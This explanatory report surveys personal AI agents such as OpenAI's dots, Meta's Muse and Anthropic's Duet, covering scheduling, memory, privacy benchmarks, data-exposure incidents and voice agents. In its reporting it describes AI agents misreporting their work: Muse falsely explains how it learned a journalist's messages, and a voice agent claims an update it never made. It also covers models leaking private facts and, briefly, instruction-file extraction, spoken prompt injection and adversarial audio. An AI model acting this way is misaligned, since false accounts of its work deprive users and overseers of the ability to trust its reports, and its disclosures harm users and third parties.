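The model runs only when the harness calls it, whether at a set time, after an event or for a periodic check, so "always-on" is slightly misleading.

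A schedule is the simplest way to start an agent unattended. Muse's virtual machine runs cron jobs, a decades-old method for starting programs at set times. For Duet's morning briefing, also a scheduled job, the agent reads the user's mail and calendar, ranks what needs doing and sometimes drafts replies.

With an event trigger, the outside service notifies the harness when something happens. Slack's *ChatGPT Agents* describes how customers can set one of OpenAI's shared workplace agents to start work when a new message arrives in Slack, a chat service for offices. This is fast, and waiting costs little because no model runs until there is something to read. But anyone who can post in the channel can also start the agent and supply some of the text it acts on.

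An agent can instead check for itself at intervals, as Duet does every few hours. Anthropic chose the interval partly because a model has to read whatever is new at each check, so checking nonstop would use up a customer's plan much faster, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. If Duet checked every three hours, a message arriving at a random moment would wait an hour and a half on average. That delay is fine for an unpaid invoice but too long when a landlord will give a flat to whoever replies first. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can miss updates between checks.

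Dots also do research when they have no assigned work. They look through the connected apps for ways to help, using tools that OpenAI restricts to reading. OpenAI says that dots can't "send messages, change app content, or control your browser or computer" during this research. In one case that Engadget reports, a dot spotted that its tester had never invoiced a publication for an article. It drafted the missing bill, and the tester approved it before it went out.

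Restricting the tools is more reliable than telling the model to be careful, because a model without a sending tool can't send an email, however badly it misreads the situation. The restriction also addresses part of the worry about unprompted work, since the user benefits if the agent notices a forgotten invoice and loses little if it is wrong. But the dot has still read mail that nobody asked it to open, and it may remember what it found. It can also carry its conclusions into later work, when it has its full tools again, so a mistaken belief formed during harmless research could lead to a harmful action.

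The read-only limit applies only to a dot's background research. If a scheduled task needs to write a file or fill in a form while the user is away, the ordinary approval rules apply. A user can pause a dot from its profile, but Tom's Guide warns that separately scheduled tasks, and work the dot has handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex, may continue until the user stops each one.

### Six agents compared

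Dots, Muse and Duet have converged on much the same design, with a rented cloud computer, a browser, a large set of connectors and a wallet. OpenClaw and Siri are the exceptions.

| Agent, source and date | Where it runs | What it can connect to | Starts work itself | How it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI, September 2026; Tom's Guide on payment, December) | OpenAI's cloud, plus the user's PC if linked | Over 4,000 apps; websites | Yes, including read-only research | ChatGPT Wallet, or cards saved with merchants |
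| Muse (Meta, September 2026) | Meta's cloud, on one virtual machine per user | Mail, Instagram, Facebook and other apps; websites; connectors it writes itself | Yes | Single-use card from Link |
| Duet (The Standard and ETV Bharat, October 2026) | A virtual machine in the cloud | Over 6,000 apps; websites | Yes, with a daily briefing and regular checks | Link or Shop Pay, with approval for each purchase |
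| Tasks in Gemini (Woodward, November 2026) | Google's cloud | Google's own apps, such as Gmail; websites | Google sold it, as Spark, as a "24/7" agent | Google Pay, in the United States |
| Redesigned Siri (The Indian Express, October 2026) | Apple devices, with Apple's servers for harder requests | Apps that work with Siri | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenClaw (early 2026) | The user's own machine | Whatever the user connects | Depends on the user's setup | Depends on the user's setup |

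Siri is the hardest to classify. Apple claims it is more capable and personal, but that doesn't establish whether it will act unprompted or spend money. Those abilities matter more for safety than how well it converses.

Availability can also be unclear. By December OpenAI was advertising dots to ChatGPT Plus customers "worldwide", but Xcelcor noticed that the release notes limited them to "supported regions". Some features in the launch announcements were also not yet available. Meta promised 1Password logins and Shop Pay for Muse "soon", and Anthropic deferred 1Password logins to a later version of Duet.

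### The user's machine or the provider's cloud

A cloud agent can work while the user's laptop is shut. It also starts on a nearly empty computer, so a bad command there can't delete the family photos on the laptop. The provider maintains the machine and can fix a security flaw for everyone at once. But the provider's computers also hold many people's credentials and the data from their connected accounts, which makes them an attractive target for thieves.

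Muse's virtual machine is the main store for everything a user puts into it. Sheasha writes that limited data leaves it, for telemetry (reports on how the software is running) and for inference (the step in which the model processes text and produces its answer). In September Meta promised a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would be encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta couldn't read the contents. This would answer much of the objection to storing a whole mailbox with Meta. But the model has to work on readable text somewhere, so how private the data would be depends on whether the protection extends to the computers that run the model.

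Running the agent at home avoids some of this. An OpenClaw user keeps the files, the credentials and the agent's notes on their own disk, and can switch the machine off. But the harness still sends the relevant mail and documents to a model company with every call, unless the model also runs at home, which takes a powerful computer. The machine must stay on for scheduled work, and the agent may be able to reach everything else stored on it.

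The owner of a personal agent also has to secure it. OpenAI, which runs persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company, sandboxes them, reviews their actions automatically, monitors them and uses trusted services outside the agents. It also gives each agent a separate identity, so that the logs show whether the agent or an employee did something. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a spare laptop is unlikely to set up all of these protections.

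Linking a PC to a dot combines the two arrangements. The agent gains access to the files and logins on the PC, while the provider's cloud still runs the agent and holds its other connections. This is useful when a document exists only on the PC, but it removes the separation that made the cloud computer safer.

For mail, calendars and money, which machine an agent runs on matters less than it seems. Summer Yue's OpenClaw ran on her own computer, but a cloud agent with the same permission could have deleted the same messages, because the mailbox was on the mail provider's servers.

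## Memory and the pooling of personal data

As it works, the agent's software writes a memory, a second store of personal information alongside the mailbox and calendar the user already had. With it, people don't have to repeat themselves, and the agent can use a detail they mentioned once, months ago. Memory also brings together facts from separate parts of a person's life, and the agent can draw on them in any message it writes.

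### How a fact enters memory and comes back

The harness has to store anything worth remembering outside the model, usually as text. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which is the current contents of the context window, from long-term memory in files or a database. OpenClaw also keeps transcripts of its sessions.

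Suppose the user mentions, while moving the dental appointment, that they take blood thinners. A typical system handles the remark like this:

1. The remark goes into the transcript of the session, along with any emails the agent opened.
2. A model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes a short note, such as "Takes blood thinners, dentist should know". It may do this during the conversation or in a later pass over the transcript.
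3. On later passes, the model merges notes that overlap and replaces those that are out of date.
4. When a new task begins, the harness selects notes to load.
5. The harness adds them to the prompt, and the model reads them together with the new request.

For the fourth step, the simplest method is to load everything. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes assistants that put all their memories in front of the current conversation. A larger store has to be searched. The software turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then fetches the notes closest to the task. These notes may be related to the task but inappropriate for it. For example, the note about blood thinners is closely related to a message telling an employer about Thursday's absence, but it doesn't belong in that message.

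Muse's memory is unusually well documented because Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, got the agent to copy out its own instruction files. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which draws on a report in Wired, describes an hourly process that can write "a page for every person in the user's life". Each page has sections for facts, history, the relationship, things in common and unfinished business. Under the instructions, inventing a detail is worse than leaving a gap. The instructions describe what Muse is supposed to do, but a user's files may contain much less. When the Tom's Guide reporter asked Muse what it knew, the answer was surprisingly sparse.

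TIME also examined Muse's instructions and, according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, found that Muse analyses the day's conversations every night and can infer goals the user never stated. One internal example is a note that a user may respond better to short nudges after 10 pm. Meta did not dispute these findings. Muse's memory includes its own conclusions, some of them drawn from mail that other people sent, so a user who thinks it holds only what they told it will underestimate it.

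### What "forget" deletes

According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users can read and edit what Muse remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or reset it, which deletes all their Muse data. Of these, only a reset clears everything Muse itself holds. By the time a user wants Muse to forget the blood thinners, the fact may be in a memory note, the transcript, an email from the clinic and a message the agent has already sent.

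TIME found that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily remove the original message containing it, and that Muse's instructions tell it not to highlight the difference, Business Today reports. A later pass over the same message could in principle write the note again. On OpenClaw the user can delete both notes and transcripts, provided they know where to look. No agent can recall what a recipient has already read. (False notes planted by an attacker can last just as long, which comes up later with prompt injection.)

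### Harmless facts that add up

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no single item is secret. A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, and in another session mentions the code they used to book it. Later the agent reads a public directory, which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent can now work out where and when the user will receive counselling. If the user asks for a packing list for that day, the answer might mention the counselling.

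A person's clinic, bank and employer each know only part of that person's life. This separation has long given people some protection because combining the parts takes effort and usually a reason, though nobody designed it as a privacy measure. A personal agent combines this information as part of its ordinary work. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendar, finances, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among the things Muse needs to connect to.

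Hobbyists do the same on a smaller scale. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) includes an interview with Danny John Kurian, a consultant in Bengaluru. He has OpenClaw summarise his Gmail and is building modules that track his groceries and vacuum particular rooms. A grocery list or a record of vacuumed rooms reveals little about him on its own, but combined with his mail, they could give a stranger a fair idea of who is at home and when.

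An agent can't solve this by refusing to store sensitive notes, because when it saves the appointment date, it hasn't yet seen the directory entry that will make the date sensitive.

### Contextual integrity

If facts can become sensitive in combination, a list of secret topics is a poor guide to what an agent may share. A better guide is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. As *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises it, privacy means that information flows appropriately, given people's social roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting. The theory doesn't sort facts into public and private. A patient who tells a dentist about medication loses no privacy, because dentists need to know and have a duty to keep it confidential.

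The dental errand involves several such flows:

| Recipient | What the errand calls for | What would breach the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Name, free times, blood thinners | The job interview that rules out Monday |
| Employer | Absence on Thursday morning | The medication or the treatment |
| Sister | New time, and that the user needs a lift | The user's overdue clinic bill |

All the information in the right-hand column is true, and the user has trusted the agent with it. The agent breaches privacy only by sending it to the wrong person. The norms for sharing are clearer in some cases than in others. Some people tell their manager about their dental problems, and some employers require a medical certificate. An agent has to judge what this user would want this recipient to know, which is harder than keeping a password secret.

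### Do models share only what a task needs?

CIMemories, from Meta's FAIR laboratory, tested this directly. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each, covering areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. It gave a model all of one person's facts as memories and asked the model to write on that person's behalf to someone such as a landlord or a loan officer. Each person had about 45 such tasks, and the model tried each one five times. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which facts the messages revealed.

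The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each fact was appropriate for each task from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from the very private to the unconcerned. They scored only the pairings of fact and task on which all three agreed, so the test leaves out most matters of taste. The violation score is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, counting only facts that it should withhold in at least one task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

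| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These scores are cumulative, so they don't mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A leak rate of one in a thousand per message gives about an 18% chance of at least one leak in 200 messages. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. A cumulative score suits a personal agent because the agent may write hundreds of messages a year for the same person, and a single disclosure to an employer can do harm.

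GPT-5's leaks often concerned the right subject at the wrong level of detail. When writing to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should have withheld. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't fix this, because they tended to share everything or nothing. Mireshghallah and colleagues see a basic trade-off between discretion and usefulness. But GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures in their table, so the trade-off looks less strict than they suggest.

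The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested GPT-5 against labels that GPT-5 had supplied, which may have inflated its results. Real products also have approval requests, so a user might notice the stray detail before the message is sent.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used a benchmark called MemJoin to test the danger of combined facts. In each of its 288 invented cases, a set of conversations together reveals something sensitive that no single conversation does. In one, the user is repaying overdue rent through a scheme at a neighbourhood centre, and later asks for a message to the letting desk about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need to mention the scheme. Six memory systems each stored the conversations in order and retrieved at most five items for the task. The team then had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, write the answer and instructed it not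 to volunteer private facts. They ran each case three times and counted a disclosure when at least two answers named the service, place and date and linked them to the user.

With retrieved memories, the model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. With the complete conversations, the rate was 22.9%, so selective memory offers some protection. Much of that protection may come from failing to supply relevant details. LangMem had the lowest rate, 5.9%, but it supplied all the relevant details in only 60.2% of trials. In those trials, 13.8% of answers disclosed the secret, nearly the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, the system with the highest overall rate. The model also completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so these rates are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would behave.

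The problem persists in newer models. *PiSAs* (2026) extends the testing to agents that serve several users at once, and the models it tests include GPT-5.6 Sol. In many of the failures it records, the task required the information, but it reached a user who had no right to see it.

Training can reduce leaks, at least on the test used to measure them. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model had a violation score of about 26% on CIMemories after 48 tasks, and a new training method kept the score below 5%. This is strong evidence that leaks are not an unavoidable result of memory, although a low score is less useful if the model also withholds what the recipient needs. Other training can increase leaks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer more of what it remembers, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

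These experiments all use invented people, but *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) built profiles from real people's computer use, including their email. Participants judged 180 of the resulting statements and flagged only 7 as breaches of contextual integrity. One participant was still surprised that the system named friends it had found in their messages.

### The journalist's Messages database

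On 19 September 2026, eleven days after Muse launched, it sent Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., a notification suggesting an idea for an article. The idea came from his conversation with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app, and the notification also mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Aten recalls "explicitly choosing not to let it have access" to his messages. When he asked Muse how it knew, it replied that it had read the notifications on his screen. He then found a record that Muse had synced his Messages database up to row 187,462, though he wasn't sure how many messages that represented.

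Meta replied on 30 September that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both the Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that gives an app access to protected files, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. David Singleton, a Meta vice president, added that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around these protections. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't on the list of apps that had requested it, according to Volny.centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

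Reece (2026), an independent developer, found some support for Meta in *Muse privacy and trust*. He added test code to his own Mac app, and macOS stopped it from reading the database. When he tried to reach the file through another program, macOS showed a permission prompt that Aten would probably have noticed. The test makes a secret bypass unlikely, but it can't rule out that Aten granted permission earlier and forgot, or that a confusing screen led him to grant it.

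Both sides agree that Muse gave a false explanation, since Singleton conceded that Muse hadn't got the information from notifications. Nobody has established how Muse got it, and the claim that it read the messages without permission remains an allegation. The false explanation matters either way, because in November Meta was still advising British users to ask Muse what it has access to. The Mac's privacy settings are a better place to check.

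### The exposed chats

The facts of the October case are much clearer. Muse let users share a conversation through a link, and anyone with the link could open it. The security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links with a single search.

When someone opens a link, their device first looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Some companies collect these lookups in searchable databases. Most shared links put their secret part after the site's name, so the lookup doesn't include it. Muse put the conversation's title and a random code in the name itself, so the databases recorded both. The code was too long to guess, but anyone with access to the databases could find it there.

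IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* reports that Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Those it opened included a small-business loan application, a bank's fraud alert with part of an account number, and a calendar of dozens of employees' holidays. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that the researchers accessed all 6,800 conversations, but that seems to be the number of links found, not pages opened. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse svela dati personali nelle chat condivise* reports that most of the pages held nothing sensitive.

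Claroc reported the problem on 8 October, but Meta suspended sharing only after journalists asked about it, according to РБК-Україна's *Скандал із безпекою Meta*. Meta confirmed the suspension on 20 October. Users had chosen to share all of these conversations, though presumably with a colleague or friend rather than anyone who searched a database. The case doesn't involve a break-in to Muse's private storage, and the reports don't establish that anyone other than the researchers looked for the pages.

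Similar mistakes had exposed chatbot conversations a year earlier. Jacobs reported in *Hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations exposed in public search engines* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 shared conversations with xAI's Grok. Exposing a personal agent's conversations could do more harm because they can include material from the user's mail and files.

### What the provider can read, use and hand over

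Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reports that Singleton told Wired the company technically could. The policies also have exceptions. Arab48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026), citing Meta's support documents, reports that the company can still access the data when it needs to support, secure or operate the service.

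Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they switch this off. It first removes details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and it excludes interactions containing private messages, such as emails. Excluding these interactions protects people more than removing names does, because a detailed account of someone's week can identify them without naming them. Business Today reports that Muse's instructions also let agents pass on anonymised lessons, including which kinds of nudges are persuasive.

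A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. *Thousands of private ChatGPT conversations found via Google search after feature mishap* (Sims) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI was under a US court order to keep all its chat logs indefinitely, including those it would normally have deleted. The order came from a copyright case brought by publishers that had nothing to do with most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep. A similar order against the maker of a personal agent could cover the agent's notes on a user's health, finances and family.

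Meta's planned Confidential VM would reduce all of these risks. It would run each virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor's hardware that keeps memory encrypted even from whoever operates the computer. In a step called attestation, the user's device would normally verify a checksum of the software inside before sending anything, to make sure nobody had altered it. Because the user would hold the keys, Meta could give a court only encrypted data, though the court could still ask the user or the company that stores the original mail.

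Meta has already built a similar system to summarise encrypted WhatsApp messages, and hired outside auditors to examine it before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded a settings file after calculating the checksum. A malicious employee could have used the file to run code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke in once reuse the system's attestation indefinitely to pass off a fake server as genuine.

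Meta fixed both flaws. It resolved 16 of the issues completely and four in part, and left eight minor ones unresolved. The auditors concluded that the approach can work if developers get hundreds of details right, but warned that the AMD hardware doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Muse's virtual machine includes a browser and runs code that the agent writes, so it probably has more of these details to get right than a system for summarising messages. Even a flawless system would only keep outsiders from seeing the data, and wouldn't stop the agent from mentioning the blood thinners in an email to the employer.

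### People who never signed up

Muse may keep pages about people who have no account with it. A user's sister, for example, might have one because she wrote to offer a lift and mentioned that her back was bad again. She can't see, correct or delete the page, and she may never learn that it exists. Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) points out that only the person who installed Muse has these controls.

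Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, defends the design by arguing that an agent needs context about the people around its user, such as the fact that an invoice comes from the plumber the user hired, or which flowers their partner likes. He has a point, since address books have always held other people's details, and nobody asks permission before telling an assistant that a guest is allergic to nuts. But an address book doesn't search its owner's mail every hour for signs of tension with a colleague. The sister meant her message for her sibling, to arrange a lift. By the standard of contextual integrity, keeping her new phone number fits that purpose much better than keeping a history of her health and her quarrels.

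There is no evidence that Meta merges these pages into one profile of each outsider, and each user's data sits in a separate virtual machine, according to Tom's Guide. Meta says it doesn't link information about non-users to any Meta account, or store it in a way that lets the company reasonably tell who it is about. This is hard to reconcile with a page about a named person, unless the statement covers only what Meta holds outside the user's virtual machine. The later discussion of liability covers whether data-protection law gives the sister any rights over the page.

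### When one company already holds the data

Pooling data doesn't have to involve sending it to anyone new. Google already stores a Gmail user's messages, and often their calendar and files. When its agent searches them for the clinic's confirmation, no other company receives a copy. Even the sister loses little privacy, because she knew she was writing to a Gmail address. A user who gave the same job to an outside agent would add a second company that could be breached or receive a court order. Apple can make a related argument for its assistant, which handles some requests on the device.

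The argument is weaker for Meta, which doesn't run a mail service and has to bring mail in from elsewhere. It does apply to Meta's own apps. Muse connects automatically to a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if they are in the same Accounts Centre, and it has access only to what the user can see there.

Keeping data with one company limits how many organisations hold it, but the company can still put it to new uses. People gave Google their mail to deliver and store, and an agent that draws on ten years of it to write to a landlord is using it for a different purpose. The leaks in CIMemories and MemJoin occurred in the text the models wrote, and would have been just as harmful wherever the memories were stored. The advantage also shrinks with each connector, because a Gmail user who links their bank and their clinic to Google's agent gives Google information it didn't have before.

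## Voice: speaking to the agent, and the agent speaking to others

In *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, Joshi reports that 63% of Gemini users talk to it out loud. He also announces that they can start long, unattended jobs by voice with Spark, now called Tasks. One misheard word in the request can make the agent do the whole job wrong while nobody is watching.

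### Two ways to build a speaking agent

The older design chains three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model reads the text and calls tools in the usual loop, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. In the newer design, a single model takes in sound and produces sound, calling tools along the way.

| | Chain of three programs | Single speech model |
|---|---|---|
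| Delay | Builds up over three steps, though they can overlap | Usually shorter |
| Interruption | Separate software must notice the user speaking and stop the playback | The model can listen while it talks, but may misjudge when to stop |
| Tone of voice | Mostly disappears when speech becomes text | Reaches the model, which may or may not use it |
| Written record | The exact text the model worked from | A transcript that may differ from what the model acted on |

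Delay matters more in speech than in writing. An agent that communicates by text can work on a problem for a minute without bothering anyone, but a minute's silence on the phone sounds like a dropped line. Both designs also have to estimate when a person has finished speaking. The software may interrupt someone who has paused to check a diary, but waiting longer to avoid this makes the conversation drag.

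A user who says "Thursday's fine" with a heavy sigh may want the agent to keep looking. A speech recogniser transcribes only the two words, while a speech model also receives the sigh but may not respond to it. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models were uneven at tasks that depend on how something is said.

The transcript becomes important when something goes wrong. With the chain, a user who said "Tuesday" and finds "Thursday" in the transcript knows the recogniser made the mistake. A single speech model doesn't need a transcript to work, so a separate recogniser often produces one for the user. That transcript can show "Tuesday" even though the model acted on "Thursday".

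### One misheard day and one misheard name

Suppose the user in the dental errand is driving and asks the agent to move the appointment to Tuesday and let Jo know. The agent mishears "Tuesday" as "Thursday".

1. It finds Thursday morning free in the calendar and phones the clinic.
2. The clinic books Thursday and gives the old slot to another patient.
3. The agent pays the deposit, changes the calendar and messages Joe, the user's manager, instead of Jo, the user's sister.
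4. It reports aloud: "All done. You're booked for Thursday at ten, and I've let Jo know."

The clinic's diary, the user's calendar and the message now all agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the wrong day. The spoken report does contain the error, but the word goes by in half a second, and the driver is expecting to hear "Tuesday". The mistake over the name is inaudible because Jo and Joe sound the same. Better speech recognition couldn't fix it, so the agent has to work out which one the user means or ask. A typed request would have contained the right spelling.

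It would help if the agent read the details back before acting. "Thursday the twelfth" gives the user two chances to notice the wrong day, and "your sister Jo" makes clear which person the agent means. But every read-back makes the conversation longer, and people chose to speak partly because it was quick.

Voice weakens supervision even when speech recognition makes no errors. A programmer can scan a list of changes, stop at an unusual one and go back, while a listener hears the items in one order at one speed. A spoken summary also has to be short, so the agent leaves things out, and the model being supervised therefore determines what its supervisor learns. Muse and dots keep fuller records on screen, but someone who used voice because their hands were busy may never open them.

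A spoken "yes" is also a weak approval for a payment. It records agreement without recording what the person thought they were agreeing to. The user may have missed the amount, or may have been answering a child in the back seat. A tap on a screen that shows the recipient and the sum is better evidence, and a fingerprint also ties the approval to a particular person. (Approval requests get a fuller treatment later.)

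### How well voice agents complete tasks

Most audio tests check whether an agent converses well, and most tests of tool use are typed. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by adapting 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a well-known set of customer-service tests. A simulated customer calls to return a purchase, change a flight or sort out a phone plan. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to look up and change records. It passes only if the database ends up in the right state and it has given the customer the required information.

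GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. The best voice agent, from xAI, completed 51% when callers had American accents and a clear line, and 38% in realistic calls with noise, varied accents and interruptions. OpenAI's voice agent completed 49% and 35%, and Google's 31% and 26%. All three were single speech models released between December 2025 and February 2026.

The gap can't all be attributed to speech, because the typed and spoken tests used different models. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, which a voice agent has little time to do. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason in this way, scored 54%, only three points above xAI's agent on a clear line. On the telecom tasks, xAI's agent beat it by 58% to 34%. A cleaner experiment would test the same language model with typed input and then with input from a speech recogniser, which Ray and colleagues leave for later work. The raw gap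 is still relevant to a user choosing how to give an agent a difficult job, because typing gives access to the stronger model.

Two people also examined 91 failed calls and attributed 77 of the failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated customer. Of the agent's errors, 29 were mistakes of logic, 26 were mistakes in transcription, and in 12 the agent made something up. Names and email addresses caused the most trouble. Agents got them wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and without them the agent couldn't verify the caller or do anything else. One agent said it had updated a shipping address without calling any tool. A customer using a screen might notice that the address hadn't changed, but a caller has only the agent's statement to go on.

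The researchers then used the 114 retail tasks to measure what each kind of difficulty does on its own:

| Calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line, American accents | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

With so few tasks, a four-point difference could easily be chance, which probably explains why interruptions seem to help xAI's agent. The agent's 18-point drop with varied accents is less likely to be chance. Google's agent lost only one point on the same accents, so such a drop doesn't seem inevitable for voice agents. The accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues call these results indicative rather than definitive.

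They also warn that voice agents may serve people with speech impediments badly, but they didn't test any such speakers. This omission is serious because speech recognisers learn mainly from typical speakers and have long struggled with slurred or stammered speech. A good score with an American accent therefore doesn't show that an agent will understand someone recovering from a stroke. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* adds emotion to the conditions that expose errors missed by tests on clean speech, and a person arranging urgent treatment may well be upset.

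Newer models still fail often. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice systems in August on 144 scenarios covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and guiding a pedestrian through a city. On a single attempt, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast succeeded 49% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 43%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 40%. The tasks differ from those in *τ-Voice*, so the similar scores don't mean that voice agents failed to improve between March and August. One system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the subject, so any single figure is only a rough guide to how it would do on a dental errand.

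Bhosale and colleagues also found that the agents that conversed best weren't the best at completing tasks. This should worry anyone who supervises an agent by listening to it, because a fluent, well-timed voice makes the agent sound competent whether or not it has done the job.

Both benchmarks use simulated callers, and in most of their scenarios the agent answers a customer's call. When a personal agent phones a clinic, it is the caller. It will still have to understand names and times over a poor line, but it has the user's calendar and can ask the receptionist to repeat something, so the benchmarks' failure rates may not apply to it.

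### Voices that aren't the user's

A microphone picks up everyone within range, so the agent has to decide which words are meant for it. In the realistic calls, Ray and colleagues measured how often each agent correctly ignored coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else. xAI's agent did so 57% of the time, Google's 54%, and OpenAI's only 6%. These sounds weren't attacks, but an agent that answers almost anything it hears is an easier target for someone trying to manipulate it through sound.

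A person can trigger a voice agent without being in the room. In 2017 a Burger King television advertisement deliberately set off Google's home speakers by asking them about a hamburger. The speakers could only read out a description, but a personal agent triggered the same way might be able to send mail. Commands could also come through a phone call, because an agent that calls a business has to listen to whatever the business plays or tells it. Instructions hidden in that audio would be a spoken form of prompt injection.

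Attackers can also alter a recording so that people hear music, noise or an ordinary sentence while the software recognises a command. Researchers have demonstrated this against several speech recognisers. The attack often works less well in a real room than in a laboratory, because echoes and distance distort the sound. The demonstrations therefore don't establish how common or reliable it would be against a phone in someone's home.

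Speaker identification is the obvious defence against strangers' voices. The user records a few phrases, and the software stores a numerical profile of the voice and later compares new voices with it. The maker has to choose how close a match to require. A loose setting accepts similar voices, such as a brother's, while a strict one may reject the user when they have a cold. Voice cloning undermines both settings, because a program can imitate a person from a short recording, and many people have left one in a voicemail greeting or a public video.

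Speaker identification is still useful for deciding whose calendar to read out in a shared kitchen, where a mistake does little harm, but it's a poor way to authorise a payment. OpenAI requires a biometric check for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which avoids the problem as long as the check doesn't rely on voice.

### Microphones and the people near them

A device that responds to a phrase such as "Hey Google" has to listen for it all the time. Normally, a small program on the device keeps a few seconds of sound, checks it for the phrase and discards it if there's no match. If there is a match, the device starts recording and sends the recording to the company. The device sometimes mistakes a similar phrase for its own and records a conversation that nobody meant to share. In a live voice session, the microphone stays open for the whole conversation, so it also picks up whatever other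 people say nearby.

ConductAtlas' *Audio Input Data Collection*, an analysis of the Gemini apps' privacy notice, points out that Google may collect the sound itself as well as the text. A recording includes features that could identify the speaker, and it may fall under European and Illinois laws on biometric data. European law gives biometric data special protection when a company uses it to identify someone, so that protection depends on what Google does with the recordings. In the October version of the notice, Google (2026) also lists contacts and call and message logs, which describe other people as well as the user, among the data from its mobile apps.

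Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure* promises that the phone deletes recordings and transcripts after 48 hours unless the user shares them. Google stores shared ones for 180 days without personal identifiers, and people may review them to improve its systems. But removing the account name from a recording doesn't disguise the voice, and the employee who answered the phone has no say in whether the user shares it.

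Bystanders at home have even less protection. Suppose the user's sister mentions her divorce in the kitchen while the agent is taking down a shopping list. If her remark reaches the transcript, it could end up in the agent's notes about her, just as details from her messages can. Microphones in glasses or pendants create the same problem in cafés and waiting rooms, where the people nearby may not know the wearer.

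A light or sound when recording starts would at least alert people. Makers could also have the agent remember only what the enrolled user says, though the software will sometimes confuse two speakers. Neither measure does much for a guest who notices the light but feels awkward asking the host to switch the agent off.

### When the agent makes the call

Google first demonstrated Duplex, its automated calling system, in 2018. The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you* describes how Duplex phoned a salon in a natural voice full of "umm's" and "ahh's". The demonstration impressed the audience, but it also raised the question of whether the person who answered knew a machine was calling. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that Duplex has identified itself as automated since its earliest public tests.

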